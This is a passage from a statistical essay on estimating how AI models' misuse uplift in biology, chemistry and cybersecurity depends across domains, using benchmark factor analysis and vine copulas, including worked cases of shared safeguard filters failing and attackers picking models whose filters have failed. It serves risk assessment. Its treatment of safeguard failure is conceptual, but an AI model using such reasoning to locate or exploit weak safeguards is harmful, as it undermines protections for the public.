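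The uplift vine therefore needs a variable for safeguards, or separate versions for models with working and failed safeguards. It should also allow for partial failures, because *PropensityBench* found that weaknesses depend heavily on the domain and that models did worse in cybersecurity than in most other domains.

Even within one domain, a model's safeguards are partly separate from its capabilities. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, on resistance to pressure, and on how usable their answers were once they complied. The correlations among the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Because the sample was only 12 models, the 95% interval for even the highest correlation runs from about zero to 0.86.

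The same people may also attempt several kinds of attack. Someone who has learned to use an AI agent well will probably benefit from it in any domain, which could offset some or all of the effect of attackers' specialisation.

Finally, a developer may release a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run it. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards in any domain. Evaluators also add the released model to the baseline of ordinary tools against which they measure later models, which lowers those models' uplift in every domain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such a baseline, and its uplift trial found no gain over a comparable open model.

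Benchmark scores reflect capability and some of the effect of tools. They mostly don't reflect the other three causes, so uplifts could depend on each other more strongly than scores do.

### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Factor analysis models the correlations between many tests using a few unobserved quantities, called factors. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If a single factor explains everything that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

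*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support keeping a second. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two. This is the kind of general capability factor that the uplift vine needs. But it doesn't cover every ability. In a smaller set of models, a visual reasoning test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 benchmarks.

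*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger factor, which explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. In the wider data, however, a coding test (HumanEval) and a test of difficult general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) had a correlation of 0.04. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the two abilities are nearly independent, but the evidence is weak. MMLU-Pro has no scores for early models, so the comparison covers a narrow range of ability, and Krakauer accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. With five models, the 95% interval for this correlation would run from -0.87 to 0.89.

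Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a single capability score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C - D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the prediction explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors had a pattern: Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

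Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component, general capability, explains about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant and mostly distinguishes Claude models, which are strong at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics.

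The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer can only raise all scores together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Ordinary scores look much the same in both worlds, but extreme uplifts may differ, because in a contingent world a developer could train a model heavily on laboratory science and produce an extreme uplift in biology alone. The essay treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view.

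*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard appears to be a proxy for model size, so a common factor need not be a common ability. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three with another that found one.

The most important question for joint uplift is whether tests in different subjects correlate less than tests in the same subject. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics and coding, and 0.68 between them, which is a surprisingly small drop.

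Tests of safe behaviour show no such agreement. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on whether they recognise unsafe actions, resist planted instructions and avoid completing harmful tasks. The median correlation was 0.22, and they retained no factors after comparing the results with random data. They consider 18 models too few for any conclusion about underlying factors, so the result does not rule out a shared cause.

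### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The most direct evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), which tested how far safety benchmarks merely track general capability. One benchmark was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Scores on the three parts had correlations with general capability of 0.875, 0.811 and 0.860, respectively. (The paper reports these as negative because it gives better scores to models with less of this knowledge.) Training compute predicted the scores about as well, which fits Kearns's suspicion about size. Resistance to jailbreaks tended to fall as general capability rose, with correlations between -0.28 and -0.43.

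*Safetywashing* doesn't report how the three domains correlate with one another, but its figures limit the possibilities. If capability has correlations a and b with two domains, the correlation between those domains must be at least

ab - √((1 - a²)(1 - b²)).

If capability is the only link between them, their correlation is ab.

| Pair | Lowest possible correlation | If capability is the only link |
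|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Biology and cyber | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Chemistry and cyber | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These limits assume that the same models took all the tests. They rule out independence between the domains, at least for this kind of knowledge in 2024 models. If the links are Gaussian and capability is the only shared cause, about 1 model in 80 would exceed the 95th percentile in all three domains. The shared multiple-choice format probably inflates the correlations somewhat, since a model that is good at such questions gains in every domain.

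Newer results are too sparse to update this estimate. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers biology and chemistry but compares only four models. Even if the two domains were unrelated, four models would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order in both. Jin and colleagues found that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge rose in every model family over 41 months of releases, but their cyber test was a pilot with three models.

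The data may improve. Epoch AI has added cybersecurity benchmarks to those it tracks (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Fitting a vine requires a table with scores for the same models in every domain, and developers who already run all the tests could publish one with little extra work.

### From scores to uplift

Correlated scores do not guarantee correlated uplifts, since even expert-level instruction led to material uplift in only one of Gupta and colleagues' four domains. Suppose that scores in any two domains have a correlation of 0.72, and that each domain's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with its uplift. If nothing else links the uplifts, their correlation is 0.6 × 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.26. If these relationships are Gaussian, the chance of passing the 95th percentile in all three domains falls from 1 in 80 at a correlation of 0.72 to about 1 in 750 at 0.26. The 0.6 is invented, and measuring the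 real correlation would take uplift trials of many models.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. This is a further problem only if the order changes between scores and uplift, because the copula depends only on ranks.

#### The upward trend

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two tests will correlate across models from different years. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance on a test of school mathematics and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. Two such tests would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58 even if they shared nothing but the trend. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations, which are higher for benchmarks that span many years.

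However, the trend explains only part of the correlation. After Krakauer removed it, the average correlation on the five benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. A forecast for the next frontier model should use correlations with the trend removed and put the trend itself into the marginal distributions. Because everyone already expects the next model to be better in both biology and cyber, the copula should describe whether a model that beats expectations in one also beats them in the other.

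#### Removing capability without creating false trade-offs

The vine's later pair copulas describe links among equally capable models. To look for such links, Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of -0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden by general ability.

Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so after removing that component, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high one must be offset by lower ones. For K tests with equal variances, this forces an average correlation of -1/(K - 1), which is -0.25 for five tests. The differences between pairs may still be informative, since the two tests of hard reasoning had a positive correlation of 0.59.

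The same problem arises when the capability score is built from the domain tests themselves. With three domains, the forced average correlation is -0.5, which an analyst could easily mistake for proof that developers specialise. The capability score should come from other benchmarks.

#### Saturated tests

Tests are also less informative at the top of the score range, where joint extremes occur. Krakauer treats a benchmark as unable to separate models once they score above 90%, but scores can bunch together below that. On the chemistry questions in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the three best models scored 78.2%, 77.5% and 77%. Even on a 400-question test, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of those three could be due to chance. Random order among the top models makes extremes in different domains seem less connected than they are.

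### Eight models in the tail

Large collections of benchmark scores contain few extreme models. The top 5% of 156 models is about 8. If 40% of these are also in the top 5% on a second test, the standard error of that share is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 8) = 0.17,

even if all the models are independent. The next table shows how it depends on the threshold.

| Threshold percentile | Models above it, out of 156 | Standard error of a 40% share |
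|---|---|---|
| 80th | 31 | 0.09 |
| 90th | 16 | 0.12 |
| 95th | 8 | 0.17 |
| 99th | 2 | 0.35 |

If 3 of the 8 models are extreme on both tests, the exact 95% interval for the share runs from 9% to 76%. For a tau of 0.5, the Frank, Gaussian, t, Gumbel and rotated Clayton copulas all fall within that interval, with shares between 22% and 71% at this threshold. Only independence, at 5%, falls outside it. By contrast, the same 156 models would estimate an ordinary correlation of 0.7 to within about 0.08. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile halves the standard error, but then most of the evidence comes from models that are not extreme. Reducing the standard error at the 95th percentile to 0.05 would take about 1,900 models.

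Joint counts across three domains are smaller still. Of 156 models, the expected number above the 95th percentile in all three is 0.02 if the domains are independent, 0.8 in the Gaussian common-factor vine with a tau of 0.5, and 8 if the domains are completely dependent. An analyst who found no such model could rule out complete dependence but could not tell whether the domains were independent or followed the Gaussian vine.

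Real models are not independent, which makes the estimate even less certain. Many are successive versions of the same model, or share training data and methods. Suppose that the 156 models come in families of six, and that family membership accounts for half of the variation. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (6 - 1) × 0.5 = 3.5. That leaves the equivalent of 45 independent models, with about 2 in the top 5%, and raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.32. The top models may be even more closely related than the rest, since a few developers build most of them.

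Wang and colleagues found this instability in the rank correlation between recognising harmless actions and avoiding harmful tasks. It was -0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. Leaving out one developer at a time gave values from -0.22 to 0.39, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Tail dependence is much harder to estimate than ordinary correlations like these.

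*Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* (Cooke, Kousky and Joe, 2010) gives a theorem that can supply some of the missing information. It applies to two quantities that each tend to rise with a shared cause and are otherwise independent. If their tail dependence coefficients with the cause are λ1 and λ2, their coefficient with each other exceeds λ1 × λ2. For example, if biology and cyber uplift each have a coefficient of 0.71 with general capability, their coefficient with each other must be above 0.50. An analyst could then estimate the link between capability and biology uplift from every model with a biology result, including those that nobody has tested in cyber. The estimates of λ1 and λ2 would still be noisy, and the bound fails if specialisation makes the domains negatively dependent among equally capable models.

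### How weak links add up

A correlation between two benchmark totals can be far higher than the correlation between the individual tasks in them. Cooke and colleagues give the formula. Take two groups of N quantities with average variance σ² and average covariance γ, both within and between the groups. The correlation between the two sums is

Nγ / (σ² + (N - 1)γ).

With 50 items in each group, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.05, the correlation between the group sums is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72. The parts specific to each item largely cancel in the sum, while the small shared part adds up.

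Cooke and colleagues found the effect in US flood insurance claims. Losses in two randomly chosen counties had an average correlation of 0.04. The correlation between the total losses of two separate groups was 0.23 for groups of 100 counties and 0.71 for groups of 500. This rise is slower than the formula predicts for counties with equal variance, which is 0.81 for groups of 100. A few counties with enormous losses probably dominate the totals, so less of the independent variation cancels out. Crop losses had an average correlation of 0.13 between counties, and the correlation between groups of 100 was 0.88.

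Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks is almost exactly what 50-item tests would produce if their items had correlations of only 0.05. High correlations between benchmarks are therefore compatible with very weak correlations between individual tasks. If a biological attack depends on one difficult step and a cyber attack on another, a model's success at the first may be a poor predictor of its success at the second. But if uplift builds up over many steps, or if harm adds up over many attackers who use the same model, even very weak correlations can make the totals rise together.

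Adding up events can also create joint extremes. Cooke and colleagues study two groups of N events, where each event has a 10% chance of happening and all of them depend on one unobserved variable, as in the common-factor vine. For uplift, each event could be a model making a dangerous task possible, the groups could be domains, and the unobserved variable could be capability. The table gives the chance that more than 70% of the tasks in one domain become possible, given that more than 70% do in the other.

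| Tasks per domain | Gumbel links | Gaussian links | Frank links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Gaussian links have no tail dependence, yet the chance climbs towards 1 as the number of tasks grows. With many tasks, luck on particular ones averages out, and only very high capability can take a model past 70%. Any model that gets there in biology is then capable enough to get there in cyber as well. Such models are rare, at about 1 in 2,400 for very long lists of tasks. With Frank links, even the most capable model makes each task possible only 55% of the time, so joint success becomes less likely as the list grows. (Cooke and colleagues say that all three columns have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the unobserved variable, but their Frank parameter corresponds to about 0.8. Matching it would make the contrast sharper.)

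How we define extreme uplift therefore affects the dependence between uplifts as well as their marginal distributions. Joint extremes can be far more likely, relative to single extremes, when the threshold requires broad competence across many tasks than when it is set on one critical task.

### Asking experts about dependence

Vines grew partly out of the practice of consulting experts when data are lacking. Cooke (2015), in *Vines in Prose*, recounts that analysts studying nuclear power plant accidents for the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to handle uncertainty in hundreds of variables. Experts gave their uncertainty about quantities that the accident models predict, and analysts worked backwards to the uncertainty in the models' parameters. The parameters often depended on one another in ways that the usual tool, a single tree of pair copulas, could not represent.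 Cooke formally defined vines in 1997 to solve this problem.

Few biologists or security researchers have useful intuitions about a copula's parameters, so it is easier to ask them a conditional-exceedance question: "Of 100 AI models in the top 5% for biology uplift, how many would also be in the top 5% for cyber uplift?" If the two uplifts were unrelated, the answer would be 5. An answer of 40 matches a Gaussian copula with a tau of 0.5, but it also matches a t copula with a slightly lower tau. The analyst can tell them apart by asking the same question about the top 1%. Under that Gaussian copula, the answer should drop to 27. An expert who still says 40 believes in tail dependence.

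The common-factor vine makes these questions much easier to assign. Biologists can judge how often the most capable models would also give the most biology uplift, and security researchers can do the same for cyber. Only the later copulas require someone who understands two domains. That person would judge whether, among equally capable models, one with unusually high biology uplift would also tend to have high cyber uplift. Experts should answer separately for models with working and failed safeguards, because otherwise they may make different unstated assumptions about whether the safeguards work.

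#### Coherence

Some sets of answers are impossible. Suppose 5% of models are extreme in each domain, and an expert says that 90% of the models extreme in biology are also extreme in chemistry and 90% are also extreme in cyber. Then at least 80% of the models extreme in biology must be extreme in all three domains. Because each domain has the same number of extreme models, at least 80% of those extreme in chemistry must also be extreme in cyber. If the expert puts that share at 20%, at least one of the answers is wrong. Reversing a question gives another check. If 5% of models pass the biology threshold, 20% pass the cyber threshold, and 60% of those that pass biology also pass cyber, then 3% of all models pass both, so 15% of those that pass cyber must also pass biology.

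Correlations have similar limits. If capability has a correlation of 0.8 with both biology and chemistry uplift, the correlation between those two cannot be below 0.28. A vine avoids the problem by asking for the correlation p among equally capable models. With Gaussian links, the overall correlation is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.36p,

which runs from 0.28 to 1 as p runs from -1 to 1. Cooke notes that this holds for any regular vine: whatever values between -1 and 1 the experts choose for its links, the result is a valid set of correlations.

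#### Calibration

Coherent answers can still be wrong, so analysts test experts on questions with known answers. To test judgments of dependence, they could use benchmark data and ask what share of the models in the top tenth on a biology test are also in the top tenth on a coding test. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. If only six of ten ranges do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The analyst can then give that expert less weight or widen the ranges. Experts who do well on benchmark questions may still judge uplift poorly, but testing them this way is better than not testing them.

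It is much clearer how to ask experts about dependence than how well they judge it. Cooke writes that data are often adequate for estimating the distribution of a single variable, but that information about dependence is "rough hewn" and relies on summary indicators and judgement. There seems to be no published test of how well experts judge dependence between misuse domains.

Language models could replace a large expert panel, and Murray and colleagues used them to estimate most of their cyber risk models. But Jin and colleagues compared a language model's grading with that of three human experts, and their results give reason for caution. The model ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance to pressure and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, respectively, on a 100-point scale. A 23.8-point error in a conditional-exceedance answer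 would turn 40% into more than 60%, and a Gaussian copula into something close to a Gumbel.

Since nobody knows which experts judge dependence well, the analyst should run the vine separately with each expert's answers before combining the results. One expert's answers may imply a 1 in 80 chance of extreme uplift in all three domains, while another's may imply 1 in 750. Averaging the answers first would hide that disagreement.

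## Checking whether the dependence stays stable

Estimates such as 1 in 80 and 1 in 750 assume that the dependence between domains is fixed. But it could differ between weak and strong models, shift from one generation of models to the next, or change when developers add safeguards and attackers respond. So a vine that fits past models well could fit the next one badly.

### Weak and strong models

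Under the simplifying assumption, the uplift vine uses the same copula, c24|1, to link biology and cyber uplift at every level of capability. That assumption could easily be false. The two uplifts might be unrelated among models too weak to run software by themselves, while skill with software could raise both among models that can work as agents.

Suppose the correlation between biology and cyber is 0.8 among the top tenth of models by capability and zero among the rest. A single Gaussian copula fitted to all the models would have a correlation of only 0.08. This is because, for a pair like this one, standard fitting converges to the average of the true copulas over all values of the conditioning variable, here capability (Spanhel and Kurz, 2015, *The partial vine copula*).

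The average is a poor guide to the strongest models. In the earlier Gaussian stress scenario, a model at the 99th percentile of capability has a 50% chance of passing its 95th percentile in each domain. If the correlation among such models is r, the chance of passing in both biology and cyber is

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

This is 40% for the true correlation of 0.8 and 26% for the fitted 0.08.

Few standard copulas satisfy the simplifying assumption. According to Nagler's review, the Gaussian and t copulas do, and the Clayton is the only Archimedean copula that does. In a three-variable Frank copula, the link between two variables strengthens as the third rises, though only up to a Kendall's tau of one third. Whether the assumption holds can also depend on which variable is the root of the vine. Nagler simulated a case where it holds with one variable as the root and fails with another. So if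 it held for an uplift vine with capability as the root, it would usually fail for one with biology as the root.

The dependence between two variables changes with a third in some real data sets but not in others. Nagler cites a study of twins in which the dependence between their birth weights changed with the length of the pregnancy, much as the link between two domains might change with capability. The dependence between male and female life expectancy also changes with a country's GDP. But the dependence between a person's blood pressure readings at two times did not vary with how much the person's body mass index changed in between. Nagler warns that researchers chose many of these data sets to illustrate methods for finding violations, so they do not show how common violations are.

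Spanhel and Kurz consider it extremely unlikely that the assumption ever holds exactly in practice. The common-factor vine would satisfy it, but only if the domains are independent at every level of capability.

### False links and worst-case errors

A violation can also make a fitted vine show links that do not exist. Nagler demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated observations of four variables, which we relabel here as capability, biology, chemistry and cyber to match the uplift vine. Capability has a Gumbel link to every domain, with a tau of 0.5. Among equally capable models, biology's links to chemistry and cyber range from a tau of -0.9 for the weakest models to 0.9 for the strongest. Chemistry and cyber are independent given capability and biology, yet the fitted vine showed strong positive dependence between them.

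The false link arises because chemistry and cyber both move with biology in strong models and against it in weak ones, so they move together in either case. The fitted vine has only an average link to biology, which is close to zero and cannot account for their shared movement.

When Nagler narrowed the range of tau to -0.4 to 0.4, the false link was still statistically significant, with a tau of about 0.08. Biology's real links looked like near-independence because the positive and negative ones cancelled out. An analyst who trusted this vine might look for a safeguard shared by chemistry and cyber and miss the links to biology in the strongest models. Nagler advises against interpreting fitted conditional links without evidence that the simplifying assumption holds.

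Mroz, Fuchs and Trutschnig (2020), in *How simplifying and flexible is the simplifying assumption in pair-copula constructions*, studied how large the error can get in the probability that every variable is at or below its own chosen percentile. In one three-variable example, two of the variables are both below their medians with probability 3/8, but the vine gives 3/16. The worst-case error is therefore at least 3/16 for three variables, and they prove that it is at least 1/8 for more than three.

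A simpler example of theirs shows how a vine can miss joint extremes. Suppose a quarter of models are above the median in all three domains, and the rest are above it in exactly one, with each domain equally likely. Any two domains are then independent. The fitted vine treats all three as independent, so it puts the chance that a model is above all three medians at 1/8 instead of 1/4. Changing the root does not help, because the pattern is the same whichever domain the analyst conditions on.

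At high thresholds, an error that is tiny on this scale can still be large relative to the true probability. Suppose each domain has a 1% chance of extreme uplift and any two domains are independent, so both domains in a given pair are extreme in 1 model in 10,000. If the third domain is extreme whenever the other two are, the chance of all three is also 1 in 10,000. A vine that modeled all three domains as independent would put it at 1 in a million. The error is about 0.0001, but the estimate is 100 times too low. Nagler's simulated vines had errors of about 0.06 and 0.03, and he notes that underestimating a probability by 0.03 can be catastrophic if the event is rare but consequential.

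Nagler still defends simplified vines, partly because the alternatives also have flaws. He fitted a hierarchical Archimedean copula, which joins variables in nested groups, to the same simulated data. This copula's largest errors were similar to the vine's, but its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two whole distributions, was higher, at 0.89 versus 0.67 when the violation was strong and 0.28 versus 0.18 when it was moderate.

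Simplified vines are also easier to estimate. Without the simplifying assumption, the error of a flexible density estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(-2/(d+4)), where n is the number of observations and d the number of variables. With it, the error can shrink in proportion to n^(-1/3) for any d. Halving the error for ten variables takes 128 times as much data without the assumption and 8 times as much with it. For the four variables in the uplift vine, it takes 16 times as much without the assumption and 8 times as much with it, so the assumption saves much less data.

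Other statisticians have disagreed about how much violations of the simplifying assumption matter. Killiches, Kraus and Czado (2016), in *Examination and visualisation of the simplifying assumption for vine copulas*, recount that a 2010 paper called simplified vines "a rather good solution" even when the assumption is far from true. Critics found this too optimistic and pointed to chemical measurements from uranium exploration. Killiches and colleagues had hundreds of these measurements, so they could see the problem when they plotted part of the data in three dimensions, and they agreed that modelling it requires a vine without the assumption.

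### Testing the simplifying assumption

*Testing the simplifying assumption in high-dimensional vine copulas* (Kurz and Spanhel, 2017) presents a test that works for whole vines. Applying it to the biology–cyber link in the uplift vine would take four steps.

1. Fit the first tree and convert each model's uplifts into percentiles among equally capable models.
2. Divide the models into groups by capability.
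3. Calculate the correlation between the biology and cyber percentiles in each group.
4. Reject the simplifying assumption if the correlations differ by more than chance would explain.

An algorithm searches for the grouping with the largest difference, using quartiles as candidate split points. The test includes a penalty to account for this search.

In one of Kurz and Spanhel's simulations with four variables, the tau of a conditional copula varied between about 0.11 and 0.56. With 500 observations, the test detected this variation 83% of the time. They then applied the test to ten real data sets with between 312 and 23,909 observations. It rejected the assumption for both non-financial data sets, on concrete and uranium exploration, and for three of the eight financial ones. The rejection rate may be lower for financial returns because a t copula often describes them well, and the t copula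 satisfies the assumption.

Nagler observes that the studies in his review all used at least several hundred observations. Nobody has joint uplift results on that scale. The largest set of benchmark scores discussed earlier covers 156 language models, so the next table shows what a test could detect if that many models had uplift results in both biology and cyber. The assumptions are that the correlation between the two domains is 0.5 among the most capable models and zero among the rest, that the analyst knows the capability level separating the two groups, and that different models' results are independent.

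| Models with the 0.5 correlation | Number | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top half by capability | 78 | 92% |
| Top tenth | 16 | 47% |
| Top twentieth | 8 | 23% |

The test is therefore weakest if the link appears only in frontier models. It also compares only correlations. If biology and cyber had a Gaussian link in weak models and a rotated Clayton link with the same correlation in strong ones, the test would have no difference to detect, even though joint extremes would be much more common among the strong models.

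A practical alternative is to give the uplift vine two versions of c24|1, one for frontier models and one for the rest. A stress scenario at the 99th percentile of capability uses only the frontier version, which experts can judge directly. The analyst can run the scenario with several values for that version, such as the 0.08 and 0.8 in the earlier example, to see how much the joint risk changes.

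### Changes between model generations

The links between abilities may also have changed over time. Krakauer grouped AI models into four periods and analysed each group's scores on the same four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
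| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the recent decline to the arrival of reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem. If that is right, a vine fitted to earlier models would overstate how dependent the domains are today. Pooling the periods hides the change. When Krakauer analysed all the models together, the first component explained about 93% of the variance.

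But the evidence for a decline is weak. With four models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.43 runs from -0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer also reports that, after removing the general factor, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. With the eight and seven models the table lists for those periods, the intervals would run from 0.61 to 0.99 and from -0.69 to 0.80, so they overlap. This is also one of the largest changes among ten pairs of tests, and some pairs will change a lot by chance. The strong negative correlation between school mathematics and graduate-level science hardly changed.

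Correlations can also fall because the newest models are all similarly capable. Suppose two test scores each consist of a shared ability with variance V and a separate part with variance S. Their correlation is

V / (V + S).

If V is nine times S, the correlation is 0.90. Halving the spread of the shared ability divides V by four and lowers the correlation to 0.69. Reducing the spread to three-tenths of the original lowers the correlation to 0.45, about the average in the latest period. In both cases, each score would still depend on the shared ability exactly as before.

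An analyst can separate the two explanations by plotting each domain's uplift against general capability. If the slope and scatter are the same for old and new models, the link between capability and uplift is stable and only the spread of capability has changed. The copulas still need updating, but the analyst can work them out from the old slopes and the new spread. If the slope or scatter has changed, older models are a poor guide to the link.

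### Vines with changing dependence

Financial statisticians have several ways to let a vine change over time. The simplest is a rolling window, which means refitting the vine to only the most recent observations. Another is to update each copula's parameter after every observation. Yu (2025), in *Time-varying Vine Copula model based on R-Vine structure*, uses the rule

θ(t+1) = k + A s(t) + B θ(t),

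where θ(t) is the parameter at time t and s(t) is based on how the parameter would have to change to make the latest observation more likely. The constant A controls how strongly the parameter reacts to new data, and B controls how long the effect lasts. In *Modeling high dimensional time-varying dependence using D-vine SCAR models* (2012), the parameters follow random processes of their own. The authors applied this approach to 29 German stocks and kept the model manageable by allowing some conditional copulas to stay constant or independent.

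In a regime-switching vine model, dependence jumps between a few states, each with its own vine, and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. The state can't be observed directly, so the fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the probability of each state on each day and refitting each state's vine with those probabilities as weights. Stöber and Czado (2012), in *Detecting regime switches in the dependence structure of high dimensional financial data*, found regime switches in several data sets with this method.

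*Regime switching vine copula models for global equity and volatility indices* (Fink, Klimova and colleagues, 2016) applies these models to eleven market indices from Asia, Europe and the United States, using 3,434 daily observations from 2002 to 2015. The researchers used rolling 250-day windows to choose the copulas for a "normal" and an "abnormal" state. Their best single-state vine had 73 parameters, and a second state adds many more.

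A four-variable uplift vine is smaller. With one parameter per pair copula, a two-state version would need twelve copula parameters and two switching probabilities. But if evaluators fully tested 20 new models a year in every domain, filling one 250-observation window would take more than twelve years, and the oldest models in it would be long obsolete by then.

A regime-switching vine may also be hard to apply to AI because it estimates the dependence in each state from repeated periods in that state. Markets return to calm after a crisis, but AI development may not return to an earlier state. If reasoning models changed the links between abilities, the next technique could change them again in a way not seen in any past model.

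### The dispute over crisis correlations

Finance researchers have long disputed whether links between markets really strengthen in a crisis. Fink and colleagues found that the tau between US shares and commodities rose sharply in 2008 and in 2014 began to return to its earlier level near zero. They interpret this as a loss of diversification, because an investor who held commodities to offset falling shares would have had less protection during the crisis. The pattern was less clear for pairs of share indices. For pairs with positive dependence, they label the copula with more tail dependence as the abnormal one, so tail links are stronger in that state partly by definition.

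However, higher volatility can produce the same pattern without any change in the links between markets. The formula V / (V + S) also gives the correlation between two markets, where V is the variance of a shared shock and S is the variance of the news specific to each market. If V equals S in calm times, the correlation is 0.5. Doubling the size of the shared shocks makes V four times S and raises the correlation to 0.8, even though each market responds to a given shock as it did before. With Gaussian shocks, tau rises from 0.33 to 0.59.

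Fink and colleagues adjusted each series for its own changing volatility before measuring dependence. This keeps turbulent days from dominating the estimates, but it does not rule out the volatility explanation. In the example, dividing each market's returns by that market's volatility leaves the correlation at 0.8, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Even a copula that never changes can reproduce the pattern. If shared shocks are occasionally very large, extreme returns in different markets will tend to coincide, as they do under a copula with tail dependence. Under either explanation, an investor is less diversified in a crisis, but would watch for changes in how markets respond to each other under one and for larger shared shocks under the other.

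The same applies to uplift. If one developer made an unusually large advance in general capability, uplifts in different domains would look more closely linked across models, even if each domain responded to capability as before. A vine fitted while the leading models were close in capability would underestimate how strongly uplifts move together after such an advance.

### Interventions

A copula describes how uplifts vary together under the conditions that produced the data, and it can mislead when somebody changes those conditions. In the Gaussian common-factor example, a cyber result at the 99th percentile raises the chance that biology passes its 95th percentile from 5% to 29%, because a high cyber result is evidence of high general capability. But if a developer reaches the same cyber result by training a model only on hacking tasks, and the training adds no general capability, the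 model's biology uplift does not change. Similarly, removing a model's hacking skills would not reduce its biology uplift.

Safeguards can change the dependence itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three domains has an independent 15% chance of extreme uplift when a model has no safeguards. All three are then extreme in 0.15³, or about 1 model in 300. Developers now add one filter that covers every domain. In 95% of cases it works and lowers each domain's chance to 0.26%, still independently. In the other 5% it fails everywhere, and each chance stays at 15%. The new chance for a single domain is

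0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.0026 = 0.01,

and the chance for all three together is

0.05 × 0.15³ + 0.95 × 0.0026³ = 0.00017.

The filter makes extreme uplift 15 times rarer in each domain and 20 times rarer in all three at once, but the domains are no longer independent. If biology uplift is extreme, there is a 75% chance that the filter has failed, and the chance of extreme cyber uplift rises from 1% to 11%. An analyst who updated the marginals but kept the old independence copula would calculate the chance of extreme uplift in all three domains as 0.01³, or 1 in a million. The true figure, 1.7 in 10,000, is about 170 times higher.

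Releasing a model's weights would reverse the change if every attacker could then remove the filter. Each domain would return to 15%, and the domains would be independent again. The joint risk would rise twentyfold, so weaker dependence does not always mean lower risk.

Attackers can also change the odds by choosing which model to use. Suppose that 20 models are available, their filters fail independently, and attackers can find a failed filter whenever there is one. The chance that at least one filter has failed is 1 - 0.95^20, or 64%. Overall, the model they choose has about a 1 in 460 chance of extreme uplift in all three domains, compared with 1 in 5,900 for a model picked at random. A vine fitted to all models with equal weight describes the available models, which may differ greatly from the ones attackers use.

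### Checks for a shared failure

Suppose that evaluators have only tested models whose filters worked. Their data show a 0.26% chance of extreme uplift in each domain and no dependence between domains, so the evaluators predict extreme uplift in all three domains for 0.0026³ of models, or about 2 in 100 million. This is nearly 10,000 times too low. Correcting the three marginals to 1% raises the estimate by a factor of about 57, and the missing dependence accounts for the remaining factor of 170.

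Better statistical methods would not help with the same data. The domains are independent when the filter works, so an independence copula fits perfectly and every pair copula passes the test of the simplifying assumption. A regime-switching vine would find only one regime. The next table compares some checks that analysts could try.

| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| More tests of models with working filters | Nothing about failures |
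| Tests of the fitted vine on those models | Nothing about failures |
| A regime-switching vine fitted to all models | The shared failure, but only with a very large sample |
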